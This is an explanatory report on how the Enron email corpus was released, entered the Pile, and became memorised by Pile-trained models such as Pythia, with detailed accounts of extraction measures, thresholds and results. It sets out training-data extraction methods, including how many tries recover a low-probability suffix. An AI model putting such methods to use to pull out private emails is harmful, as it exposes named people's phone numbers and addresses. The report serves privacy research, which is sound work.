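# Personal emails memorised by language models: the Enron corpus in the Pile

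## What are the Enron emails, and how did they get into language models?

The Enron corpus is a public collection of several hundred thousand emails from the mailboxes of about 150 employees of Enron Corporation, an energy company in Houston, Texas, that collapsed in December 2001. A US regulator published the emails in 2003 while investigating the company, and researchers have used them ever since to study how people write and organise email. In 2020 the collection became one of the 22 parts of the Pile, an open dataset of English text for training language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Models trained on the Pile can reproduce some of its text word for word, including private emails that contain names, email addresses and phone numbers.

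### How the emails became public

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, was investigating whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western states. A FERC contractor copied the emails at Enron's headquarters over two weeks in May 2002. On 5 March 2003 FERC announced that it intended to publish the evidence it had collected and allowed one week for comments. Eighteen companies or organisations and a federal prosecutor in Texas responded, but Enron did not. FERC then offered to leave out personnel details if companies or individuals pointed them out by 24 March. According to FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004), one company did so and Enron again did not. The emails went online on 26 March.

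Within days of the release, Enron employees worried about their personal information called the Commission's enforcement hotline, and on 28 March the company filed the first of seven motions to have material taken down. On 7 April a federal appeals court ordered the Commission to remove all the Enron emails from its website, which it did the same day. Apart from a few early removals, the whole release had been public for twelve days.

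The Commission then invited companies, current and former employees, and anyone else whose details appeared in the data to name the documents they wanted permanently removed. They named 124,697, not counting duplicate requests. In three orders between September 2003 and March 2004, the Commission withheld 5,128, then 15,806, then 8,151 of these, a total of 29,085, or a little under a quarter. The last batch contained US social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam. The Commission cleared the other 95,612 documents for re-release. Later rulings may have changed these totals somewhat, since FERC's *Order on Rehearing* (2004) was still addressing objections that May.

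Under this procedure, staff reviewed only the documents that someone had asked them to review, and every other document went back on the website. A former employee who followed the news could ask for a removal, but a relative, supplier or job applicant who had once written to an Enron address had little reason to know there was anything to remove.

The Commission had posted the emails in a form that researchers could hardly use. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. In a widely repeated account, Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst bought them for the same price. Kaelbling's purchase is better supported, because William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University, who has distributed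 the data since 2004, also names her as the buyer on his *Enron Email Dataset* page (2015). Cohen, Kaelbling and colleagues at the research institute SRI International wanted the messages for CALO, a military-funded project to build a software assistant that could learn its user's habits. SRI staff repaired the files, and Cohen put them on the web.

Carnegie Mellon's version was also redacted. It has no attachments, and its maintainers deleted some messages at the request of affected employees, though Cohen does not state how many they deleted. He lists versions from March 2004, August 2009, April 2011 and May 2015, and asks anyone who holds an older one to replace it or make the same changes by hand, but he cannot enforce this. MuckRock's *Terabytes of Enron data have quietly gone missing* found that the Commission's own hosted collection had been offline since at least August 2013. Copies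 still exist, and the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* record (2015) covers one that the library downloaded from Carnegie Mellon in January 2019.

### What the messages hold

Much of the corpus is office routine, such as lunch plans and meeting notes, but the rest is more personal. MIT Technology Review described flirtations that exposed at least one extramarital affair, and reported that the first release included social security numbers and bank records. Ten years after that release, the magazine's reporter looked through a few hundred messages in one executive's "sent" folder and still found a home phone number, the name of the man's wife and an unkind opinion of a former colleague. The executive said he had been most disturbed in 2003 by the publication of his exchanges about staff complaints and job candidates. One of those candidates had been upset to find the messages online.

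The best evidence of what the Commission's review missed comes from a 2013 search of a separate edition of the emails, published by EDRM, a group that sets standards for handling electronic documents in lawsuits. The firm BeyondRecognition found more than 7,500 personal details that nobody had blacked out, including identity and card numbers, birth dates, phone numbers and home addresses, as ComplexDiscovery reported. Most belonged to Enron employees, but some belonged to their spouses and children or to outside contractors. Within weeks, EDRM and the software company Nuix removed over 10,000 high-risk items, including health and financial information, according to *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (2013). EDRM has since withdrawn its two earlier versions, which EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* lists as no longer available.

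None of this gives a count for the Carnegie Mellon version, the one that matters for language models. That version lacks the attachments, which may have contained some of the worst material, and it had its own deletions. But it comes from the same release, and no source describes a search of it as thorough as Nuix's.

A collection of 150 mailboxes covers far more than 150 people, since it includes whatever outsiders sent in. Bryan Klimt and Yiming Yang's *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (2004) reports that the largest thread contains 1,124 virtually identical messages, found in the deleted items of Enron's former chairman, all demanding that he donate the proceeds of his share sales. Klimt and Yang took the messages for spam. The subject suggests a letter-writing campaign by members of the public, in which case many of the senders had no other connection with Enron. Cohen asks researchers to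 remember that many of the people in the data had nothing to do with the conduct under investigation.

### Why the counts differ

Reported sizes of the corpus range from 200,000 messages to well over a million, mostly because sources count different versions.

| Version | Messages |
|---|---|
| The Commission's release of March 2003 | 1.5 to 1.6 million |
| Raw copy described by Klimt and Yang, 158 users | 619,446 |
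| Carnegie Mellon's distribution, about 150 users | 517,431 |
| Enron part of the Pile | 517,401 |
| Klimt and Yang's cleaned copy, 158 users | 200,399 |

MIT Technology Review gives the higher figure for the original release, and the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* gives the lower one along with the Carnegie Mellon count. The steepest drop, from 619,446 to 200,399, came when Klimt and Yang removed folders that Enron's mail software had created, with names like "all_documents", which held second copies of messages already filed elsewhere. They wanted to test programs that sort mail the way a person would. Carnegie Mellon's half-million messages lie between the two totals. Its preparers removed some duplicates and some private messages, but no source exactly reconciles their total with the 619,446.

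The dates vary as well. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) gives a range from January 1998 to February 2004. A contractor collected the mail in May 2002, so the end date cannot be right, and some messages presumably have wrong timestamps.

### How the emails entered the Pile

For roughly its first fifteen years, the corpus was used mainly to test email software and study office life. Quartz's *The emails that brought down Enron still shape our daily lives* reports that Google also used it to train the prototype of Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence, but not the final product.

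EleutherAI, a volunteer group of researchers who wanted to build large language models in the open, published the Pile on the last day of 2020. Most training data at the time came from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020), in *The Pile*, argued that a model would learn more from a mixture of sources, so they combined filtered web pages with medical papers, books, computer code, court opinions, patents, chat logs and more, 825 GiB of text in all. The Enron emails are the smallest of the 22 parts, at 0.88 GiB. The builders set each part's share by deciding how many times a model should go through it, and they set Enron to two, so that the emails make up 0.14 per cent of the data a model trains on. (The emails also repeat one another, which multiplies the copies further.)

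The Pile's creators explain in one sentence that they included email to help models handle it as a kind of writing, which the other parts of the Pile hardly contain. They ran a program that extracted the body of each message and made it a separate document. This dropped the message's own header, with its sender and recipient fields, but a body normally includes whatever the writer typed at the bottom, which in office mail is often a name, a job title and a phone number.

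Gao and colleagues marked the Enron emails as public and used within the host's terms, but not as used with the writers' permission. They acknowledged that the people concerned never had a chance to agree. They generally documented troubling material and left it in, but they excluded the US Congressional Record because it contained so much racist speech, and a collection of erotic fiction partly because of its stereotypes. They don't describe excluding anything because it contained personal information.

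The datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins and risks, came a year later and gives less detail on this point. Biderman and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether anyone had notified the people in the data, whether those people could withdraw consent, and whether anyone had analysed the likely effects on them. They answered "Not applicable" when asked whether the data could identify individuals. That answer is hard to reconcile with half a million emails by named people. They also wrote that any confidential material in the Pile was already public. A later section discusses whether earlier publication settles the privacy question.

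### How much personal information the Pile contains

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues carried out the first large audit in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (2023). They searched all 210 million documents of the Pile with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines text patterns with trained models, and separately with hand-written patterns alone. To test how reliable the results were, they checked by hand a random sample of 200 detections for each type of personal information and method, scoring how closely each detection matched a real detail of its type. The sample came from C4, another web dataset that they searched in the same way.

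| Type of detail | Found in the Pile by Presidio | Found in the Pile by patterns alone | Accuracy in C4 (Presidio / patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 13.3 million | 13.8 million | 99% / 98% |
| Phone number | 23.2 million | 74.4 million | 94% / 91% |
| US social security number | 12.5 million | 61.0 million | 46% / 25% |
| Credit card number | 0.7 million | 19.1 million | 13% / 12% |

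Only the email address counts in the first row are reliable, because the two methods agree on them and were nearly always right about email addresses. Their phone number counts differ threefold in the Pile but were close in C4, so the C4 accuracy scores probably overstate how well the pattern search works on a dataset full of code and mathematics. Most of the social security and card numbers counted are false alarms, such as product codes and patent numbers that happen to have the right number of digits. The audit covers the Pile as a whole, so it does not show how many of the 13 million addresses come from the Enron emails.

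### Which models trained on it

By January 2022 Biderman and colleagues had listed five models or model families trained on the Pile. Three of them, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, are open models from EleutherAI and people close to it. The other two are Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Wu Dao, from China. Other developers used selected parts of the Pile, as Microsoft and Nvidia did for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The datasheet lists that model under many of the Pile's components but not under Enron. The most important addition since then is Pythia, a series of models of different sizes that EleutherAI released in 2023 so researchers could study how training works.

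In 2026 the Pile is useful mainly for research. The models trained on it are small and weak by current standards, but anyone can download them and, with a copy of the Pile, look up the exact text they were trained on. Few models allow both, which is why so much of the evidence on memorised email comes from these. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) point out in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that many training datasets have no documentation of the personal information they contain. When a model's training data is undisclosed, an outsider cannot easily tell a memorised phone number from an invented one.

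The Pile has become harder to get. A Danish anti-piracy group forced the removal of the Pile's collection of pirated books in 2023, and by 2024 the dataset was no longer available from its original site, although copies still circulate. In June 2025 EleutherAI and a group of partners released a successor, the Common Pile, which includes only text whose licence permits its use in training language models. They adopted that rule because of copyright, but it also matters for the Enron emails, because the people who wrote to and from Enron never licensed their messages.

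### What it means for a model to memorise an email

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters are then adjusted slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The Enron part of the Pile supplies roughly 290 million tokens, each of them twice. Gao and colleagues trained identical models on equal amounts of text from the Pile and from a filtered web dataset, then tested both on Enron emails held back from training. The model trained on the Pile scored 0.83 bits per byte and the other scored 1.33, where a lower number means better prediction.

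Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as that a greeting opens a message and that "please let me know if you have any" is often followed by "questions". Memorisation is when training stores a particular piece of text in the model's parameters, so that the model gives that exact text a very high probability. Suppose the training data contained the invented line "You can reach Mira Oakes on 555-0142". Knowledge of English is enough to predict that digits will follow "on", but not which digits. If the model gives 555-0142 a much higher probability than the thousands of other possible numbers, it has almost certainly stored that line or another with the same name and number. Completing a stock phrase correctly is much weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that had never encountered the message might do so too.

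Extraction means getting a model to output what it has memorised, most simply by typing the beginning of a message and letting the model continue. Subramani and colleagues tested 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that they had checked by hand, and a Pythia model repeated 13.6 per cent of them exactly. A failed attempt at extraction does not prove that a model has memorised nothing, because a different prompt might bring the text out. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes between an attacker's attempts to find out who supplied the training data and attempts to find out whom the data is about. The distinction matters for email because a message that one person wrote may reveal another person's phone number.

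## Why do the same emails appear many times in the Pile?

The Enron part of the Pile holds 517,401 emails, but fewer than half of them are distinct messages. Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EnronQA*, measured the repetition in Carnegie Mellon's 2015 release while building a test for programs that answer questions about a person's mail. They counted two emails as near-duplicates when at least 90 per cent of their text overlapped. Removing near-duplicates cut the collection from 517,401 emails to 228,098. They then removed every email whose entire text also appeared inside another one, which left 192,759 emails, or 37 per cent of the original collection.

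### Copies within and between mailboxes

Carnegie Mellon distributes each message as a separate file, according to *Converting the Enron Email Dataset to mbox Format* (2016), and sorts the files into folders under each employee's name. A message in two folders is therefore two files, which become two documents in the Pile. The automatic folders that Klimt and Yang deleted, such as "all_documents", held about two thirds of the messages in their raw copy of the corpus. That copy was larger than Carnegie Mellon's release, so the proportion does not apply exactly to the release, but there is no evidence of any other kind of repetition on this scale.

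Messages also recur across mailboxes. If both the sender and the recipient were among the 150 or so employees in the collection, each could have kept the message, and a notice to a whole department could appear in dozens of inboxes. *Vertex Nomination via Content and Context* (2012) mentions duplicates in many people's inboxes. *CEREC* (2021), a dataset for working out which person or thing a word in an email refers to, notes that one thread may be in several users' directories. *This Email Could Save Your Life* (2019), on writing subject lines automatically, describes removing such copies so that no test email would also appear in the training data.

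None of these works counts the cross-mailbox copies separately, but *Vertex Nomination* gives a rough idea of their scale. It used only messages that one of 184 listed employees had sent to another, which left about 27,000 of the 500,000. Copies held by both sender and recipient are therefore probably much rarer than folder copies, although the 27,000 exclude messages that an outsider sent to several employees at once.

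Some near-duplicates are separate emails with almost the same text, rather than copies of one email. The filter that Ryan and colleagues used also caught newsletters and automated reports that went out every day with only a few details changed. The near-identical messages to Enron's former chairman are a similar kind of repetition.

### Quoted messages and signatures

Office mail programs usually paste the earlier message underneath a reply or a forward. The threads in *CEREC* average six messages. If every message in a six-message thread quotes everything before it, the text of the first message appears six times, even if each email is stored only once. Ryan and colleagues found 35,339 emails that another email contained in full, after removing near-duplicates. The true number of quoted messages is higher, because they counted only exact matches, which excludes quotations that the writer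 trimmed or that the mail program changed by adding a mark to the start of each line.

Quoting also preserves some of the header information that the Pile's builders stripped out. Mail programs often copy the header of a quoted message into the body of the new one, where the addresses become ordinary text.

An employee whose signature includes a job title and phone number repeats them in every message, even if the messages quote nothing and have nothing else in common. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) uses signatures as its example of how an address or number recurs, first in every message a person sends and then in every reply that quotes one. A program that looks for duplicate messages would miss this repetition, which limits deduplication as a remedy.

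### Two passes, and possible copies elsewhere

The Pile's builders also included the whole set of Enron emails twice, so a model trains on every copy of an email two times. They included Wikipedia three times and the largest collection of web pages once.

| Part of the Pile | Size | Passes | Size after repetition | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.88 GiB | 2 | 1.76 GiB | 0.14% |
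| English Wikipedia | 6.38 GiB | 3 | 19.13 GiB | 1.53% |
| Filtered web pages (Pile-CC) | 227.12 GiB | 1 | 227.12 GiB | 18.11% |
| Whole Pile | 825.18 GiB | – | 1,254.20 GiB | 100% |

Gao and colleagues gave extra weight to academic writing, which they considered the best text, and to small parts of the Pile, which would otherwise have had little effect. They allowed no part more than three passes and mostly stopped at two. The Enron emails were the smallest part, so they were an obvious candidate for extra weight. They would have made up 0.11 per cent of the data if every part had been given a single pass.

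The dataset stores the second pass over the emails as repeated text. The builders drew documents at random from the 22 parts, in proportion to each part's number of documents and passes, until the Pile reached its planned size. This left roughly two copies of each email, which were scattered when the builders shuffled the result into 30 files. According to EleutherAI's *The Pile Replication Code*, the numbers of passes apply to a model trained on about 1.2 terabytes. A model trained for longer processes each email more often, and a model whose training stops early processes some of them only once.

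Enron emails may also appear in other parts of the Pile. People have posted them on websites and in software repositories, and the Pile draws on both. Its GitHub part took files under 100 kilobytes from repositories with more than 100 stars, and almost any single email is under that size. The Pile's builders never compared documents across parts, so any such copies would have remained. No one has published a count of them, so there may be few or many.

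### Did anyone remove the duplicates?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about duplication in the Enron emails. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues say the Pile contains multiple copies of the Enron dataset. They drew 10,000 unique emails for their tests. Makhlouf and colleagues write that "preprocessing and deduplication removed some information from the original corpus".

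The Pile's documentation supports Cooper and colleagues. Gao and colleagues report that they didn't have enough computer memory to search the whole Pile for duplicates, so they searched only within the two collections of web pages they thought most likely to contain them. They found duplicate rates of 28 and 26 per cent. The emails, which they didn't search, were far more repetitive. Ryan and colleagues marked 56 per cent of them as near-duplicates, even though they used a 90 per cent threshold, much stricter than the 50 per cent overlap that Gao and colleagues used.

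In the Pile's datasheet, Biderman and colleagues describe their document counts as "after deduplication", which may have caused the confusion. Yet their count for the Enron part is 517,401, exactly the number of messages in Carnegie Mellon's 2015 release, and they state that the Pile contains the entire dataset. (The Linguistic Data Consortium's slightly higher count of 517,431 presumably describes an earlier version.) Removing duplicates would have lowered the total by hundreds of thousands.

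Makhlouf and colleagues are still right that some information was lost. Dropping the headers removed any address that appeared nowhere else. The Pile's builders also set aside about 10 GiB of it for testing and deleted all exact copies of those documents from the training data. Repeated emails were more likely to be lost this way. Ten GiB is about 0.8 per cent of the Pile, so an email with eight identical copies had roughly a 6 per cent chance of having at least one set aside. In that case the training data lost every copy, whereas ordinary deduplication would have kept one.

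Makhlouf and colleagues do not say which step they mean by deduplication. EleutherAI (2020) published a separate script for preparing the Enron emails. The matching totals show that the script did not discard whole messages, but it may have shortened or altered their text.

The leftover duplicates also weaken Gao and colleagues' finding that training on the Pile makes a model much better at predicting held-out Enron emails. They removed exact copies of the held-out emails from the training data, but not near-copies or quotations, so part of the improvement may come from training on the same messages.

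### One message followed through

Suppose Mira Oakes, an invented Enron employee, emails two colleagues, Theo and Ines, and signs with her name and her number, 555-0142. The collection includes all three mailboxes. Each mailbox keeps two copies of each message, one in the folder where it belongs and one in "all_documents", so Mira's message becomes six files. Theo replies to both women and quotes the message. Mira answers, again with her signature, and her mail program quotes the whole exchange. Ines then forwards everything to a supplier whose mailbox is not in the collection.

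| Message | Files | Times the number occurs in each | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's first message | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Theo's reply, quoting it | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Mira's answer, quoting both | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Ines's forward of the exchange | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | – | 28 |

The Pile's two passes double these counts. Mira's phone number appears 56 times in training and the text of her first message 40 times, although she typed that message only once. The supplier's signature would not appear at all if the supplier never replied.

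Most real messages appear in fewer files than those in the example, which has five files per message. In Ryan and colleagues' figures, the average is about 2.3 files for each message left after they removed near-duplicates. But the example involves only four short emails and three people, and many office exchanges ran longer.

### How often each address and number occurs

Makhlouf and colleagues listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 ten-digit phone numbers that occur both in the original Enron corpus and in the Pile's version of it, and counted how many times each one occurs in the training data.

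| Occurrences | Email addresses | Share | Phone numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 2% | 564 | 2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 27% | 8,566 | 31% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 18% | 4,323 | 16% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 33% | 8,238 | 30% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 13,232 | 15% | 4,146 | 15% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 4,422 | 5% | 1,425 | 5% |

Only one address in fifty occurs once, and more than half occur at least six times.

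The second pass would produce the sharp rise from 1,806 addresses with one occurrence to 23,173 with two or three, because an address that occurs once in the public release should occur about twice in the Pile. But folder copies would produce the same pattern, and Makhlouf and colleagues do not say whether their count covers both passes. If it covers only one, a model trained on the whole Pile is exposed to each detail about twice as often as the table indicates.

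An address can also reach 50 occurrences in the table either because its owner wrote 50 separate emails or because a few emails were copied many times, as happened with Mira's. No published count separates these cases.

### Why repetition strengthens memorisation

Training on a text once changes a model's parameters only slightly, and training on billions of other tokens can undo the change. Repeated text pushes the parameters in the same direction each time. Repetition matters most for details such as phone numbers, which a model cannot guess from knowing English.

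Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how duplication affects memorisation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile. They grouped passages by how many times they occurred in the training data, gave the models the beginning of each passage, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages the models completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

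That result is a correlation observed in existing text. Passages that occur hundreds of times are often licence notices or other standard wording, which might be easier for a model to learn for reasons unrelated to the number of copies. The same problem applies to Enron email addresses, since many follow a predictable pattern.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, controlled the repetition themselves. They inserted book passages, test questions, court cases and made-up biographies into a large collection of web text, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, systematic differences between the groups must come from the number of copies. They also deleted 7,540 documents that already matched the inserted material, so that the counts would be right.

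The main experiment used eight models, with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of training text. Each model trained with the insertions had a matching model trained without them. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set. This is a little over half the Enron emails' share of the Pile.

Memorisation rose with the number of copies in nearly every test. Sixteen copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to choose a missing detail from a list with close to 100 per cent accuracy when it was given the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when it was given only the person's name. Choosing from a list is also easier than producing a phone number without any options, so 16 copies is not a general threshold for extraction.

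The number of copies needed also depends on how memorisation is measured. For Wikipedia passages, the same model gave measurably higher probability to text that appeared four times in its training data, but its rate of exact reproduction began to differ only at 16 copies. A model can therefore give an email higher probability because the email was in its training data, even when no one can get the model to repeat it.

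At the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues say their larger training set is about 1.6 times the size of Pythia's, so Pythia's falls between the two. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised text after fewer copies than the smaller models did.

The timing of the copies strongly affected how much a model memorised. The researchers trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the material during only part of the training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on the same copies spread across the whole of training. Because the Pile is shuffled, a rare email may appear only early in training and be forgotten, but an email with 40 scattered copies keeps appearing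 until training ends.

In another version of the experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of the biographies with reworded ones, and the models still learned the personal details. At high numbers of copies, the larger model was better at supplying details from a name alone when trained on reworded copies than when trained on exact ones. A signature that appears beneath many different emails is partly similar, since its wording stays the same while the text around it changes. This may make signatures easier to memorise than their number of occurrences alone would suggest, but no one has run the experiment on email.

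## How much email text can the models reproduce word for word?

Cooper and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Enron emails. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 3.84 per cent of the emails. The share was 6.52 and 7.80 per cent under two more sensitive measures. All three figures come from the same model and emails, and differ only in what counts as a reproduced email.

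### Three ways to count a reproduced email

Each measure splits a training text into a prefix, which the tester gives to the model, and a suffix, which the model should reproduce. In the Enron experiments, each is 50 tokens long, which is roughly 160 characters, or two or three lines, of these emails.

Greedy extraction is the simplest measure. The tester takes the token with the highest probability after the prefix, adds it to the text and repeats the step until there are 50 new tokens. If g is this continuation and s is the true suffix, the email counts as extracted when

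g = s

with all 50 tokens matching. The procedure is cheap and gives the same result every time, and AI developers often report greedy rates when they release a model.

A greedy test can miss text that a model has memorised, because choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the training data of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, second for the 37th, and first again for all the rest. The greedy continuation went wrong at the 37th token and never returned to the original text. If the model instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it would produce the whole suffix 16.2 per cent of the time.

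Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which uses the probability of the true suffix itself:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token after the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second token after the prefix and the correct first token, and so on. Running all 100 tokens through the model once gives all 50 probabilities, so the tester doesn't have to generate any text. The Enron experiments assume a common setting in which the model picks each token from the 40 most likely, so a suffix has a probability of zero if any of its tokens is outside the top 40 at its position.

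Cooper and colleagues count an email as extracted if p is at least 0.001. They took this threshold from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It is harder to reach than it looks:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Reaches 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.6 | yes |
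| 0.9 | about 0.005 | yes |
| 0.8 | about 0.00001 | no |

To pass the probabilistic measure, the tokens' probabilities need a geometric mean of about 0.87. An email in the last row would fail it but pass a greedy test, since a token with a probability of 0.8 is always the most likely one. So although the probabilistic measure finds more emails overall, it can reject some that the greedy measure accepts.

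Gao and colleagues measured 0.83 bits per byte on held-back Enron emails. At that rate, an average 50-token stretch of ordinary email has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁰, far short of the threshold. Standard phrases are far more predictable than average, so this calculation cannot replace a test on control emails.

A suffix with a low probability may still appear if someone tries often enough. The chance that it appears at least once in n independent tries is

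1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a probability p = 0.001 of success, the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 tries, which is a small number for anyone who runs Pythia on their own computer.

Near-verbatim extraction also counts continuations that are almost right. An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one token. Cooper and colleagues add up the probabilities of all continuations within five edits of the true suffix:

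P₅ = the sum of p(v) over every 50-token continuation v that is at most five edits from s

An email counts if the probabilities of its exact ending and close variants add up to at least 0.001. Suppose the exact ending of an invented email has a probability of 0.0004, and three versions with different punctuation have probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002. The exact ending alone falls below the threshold, but the four probabilities add up to 0.0014, so the email counts.

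A high near-verbatim rate does not mean that the models reproduce the details in the emails correctly. A near-verbatim match may contain a misplaced comma, which for most purposes makes no difference to a leak, or a wrong digit in a phone number, and the measure treats both edits the same way.

### Adding up the near copies

No one can calculate P₅ by checking every possible near copy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token passage. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100,000 sampled continuations for a single email to reliably measure a total probability of 0.001.

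The researchers use a search that takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It builds continuations one token at a time. At each step it extends each partial continuation with its 40 most likely next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last token it keeps all 800. The researchers then discard every continuation more than five edits from the true suffix and add up the exact probabilities of the rest.

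The sum is a lower bound, because the search may drop some near copies but never overcounts probability. The search works well for memorised text because such text stays close to the model's first choices. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would push a continuation's probability below the 0.001 threshold. Any single continuation that reaches the threshold therefore has at most nine such tokens out of 50.

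Cooper and colleagues checked the search against the exact suffixes, whose probabilities they had also calculated directly. The search recovered 80 per cent of the extractable emails for the smallest Pythia model and 94 per cent for the largest. Because it missed some, the true near-verbatim rates are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

### Results for four sizes of model

In their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues used unique emails of at least 100 tokens from the Enron part of the Pile. They took the first 100 tokens of each email and tested four Pythia models on these excerpts.

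| Parameters | Greedy | Probabilistic, exact text | Control emails extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.74% | 1.92% | 0 of 2,000 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.81% | 3.53% | 0 of 2,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.86% | 5.16% | 0 of 2,000 |
| 12 billion | 3.84% | 6.52% | 0 of 2,000 |

The greedy rate rises about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, and the probabilistic rate rises more than threefold. All four models were trained on the Pile, so extra copies of the emails cannot explain the increase. Hayes and colleagues reported that extraction from Enron emails roughly doubled with each doubling of parameters. The increase in the table is slower, at about 1.4 times per doubling for the probabilistic rate, but it continues up to the largest model tested.

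The 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 780 of the 10,000 emails near-verbatim, a rate of 7.80 per cent. Of the emails that the search found for this model, 78 per cent reached the threshold on their exact wording alone. The figure for the smallest model was 55 per cent, which implies a near-verbatim rate of about 2.8 per cent.

Larger models also reproduced the emails more precisely. For the median extracted email, the exact suffix made up 5 per cent of the near-verbatim probability in the smallest model and 62 per cent in the largest. Cooper and colleagues interpret this as blurrier memorisation in small models.

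Even in the largest model, a fifth of the extracted emails had no chance of appearing word for word, and all of their probability came from near copies. At every model size, a distinct group of emails had probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1 of being reproduced exactly, but well above 0.1 when near copies were included. A test that accepts only exact text detects the emails in this group but understates how likely the model is to produce them by a factor of roughly two to ten.

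### Why the control emails matter

Researchers run the same test on text the model did not train on to see how often it completes an email by guessing. Cooper and colleagues used 2,000 legitimate messages from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters, and none passed any of the three measures. The true rate of such false alarms for emails like these is therefore very probably below 0.15 per cent, so guessing can account for only a tiny part of the 7.80 per cent.

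To clean the controls, the researchers first read through the collection and removed the many messages that consisted of news articles. Those articles had probably also appeared on websites, and so perhaps in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues, who had earlier used 10,000 emails from the same collection, do not describe this step. They measured the share of suffixes that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model would produce with 90 per cent certainty within 500,000 tries. It was 4.4 per cent for Enron and 0.3 per cent for the controls. If some controls contained news that the model had memorised, part of that 0.3 per cent was real extraction and the gap is wider than it appears.

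Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that an extraction test proves little unless it compares results on training text with results on new text. In their extreme example, a tester asks a chatbot to repeat a passage pasted into the prompt. The chatbot does this equally well with training text and new text, so its success is not evidence of memorisation.

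To measure how the length of the suffix affects the result, they also tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended. With 10-token suffixes, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, which were counted as false alarms. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only false alarm turned out to be text that the model had trained on. The 50-token Enron tests are therefore reliable, but a test of something as short as a phone number needs its own controls.

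The control emails imperfectly match Enron's. They come from different people and a later period, and Enron's emails may contain more standard wording. Enron emails held back from training would be closer in style, but the training data may still contain near copies of them. A test that used them as controls could therefore count some memorised messages as false alarms.

### Other tests on the same emails

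Two other groups ran tests with greedy decoding on 10,000 Enron emails, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit from Meta for measuring how much models leak, and demonstrates it on the largest Pythia model.

| Parameters | Hayes and colleagues | Cooper and colleagues | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.76% | 0.74% | – |
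| 2.8 billion | 1.3% | 1.81% | – |
| 12 billion | 3.07% | 3.84% | 4.5% |

The three groups' results are similar in scale, but those for the largest model differ too much to be explained by chance in samples of 10,000. Melis and colleagues warn that results depend on how researchers prepare the emails, and that Hayes and colleagues did not fully describe how they prepared theirs.

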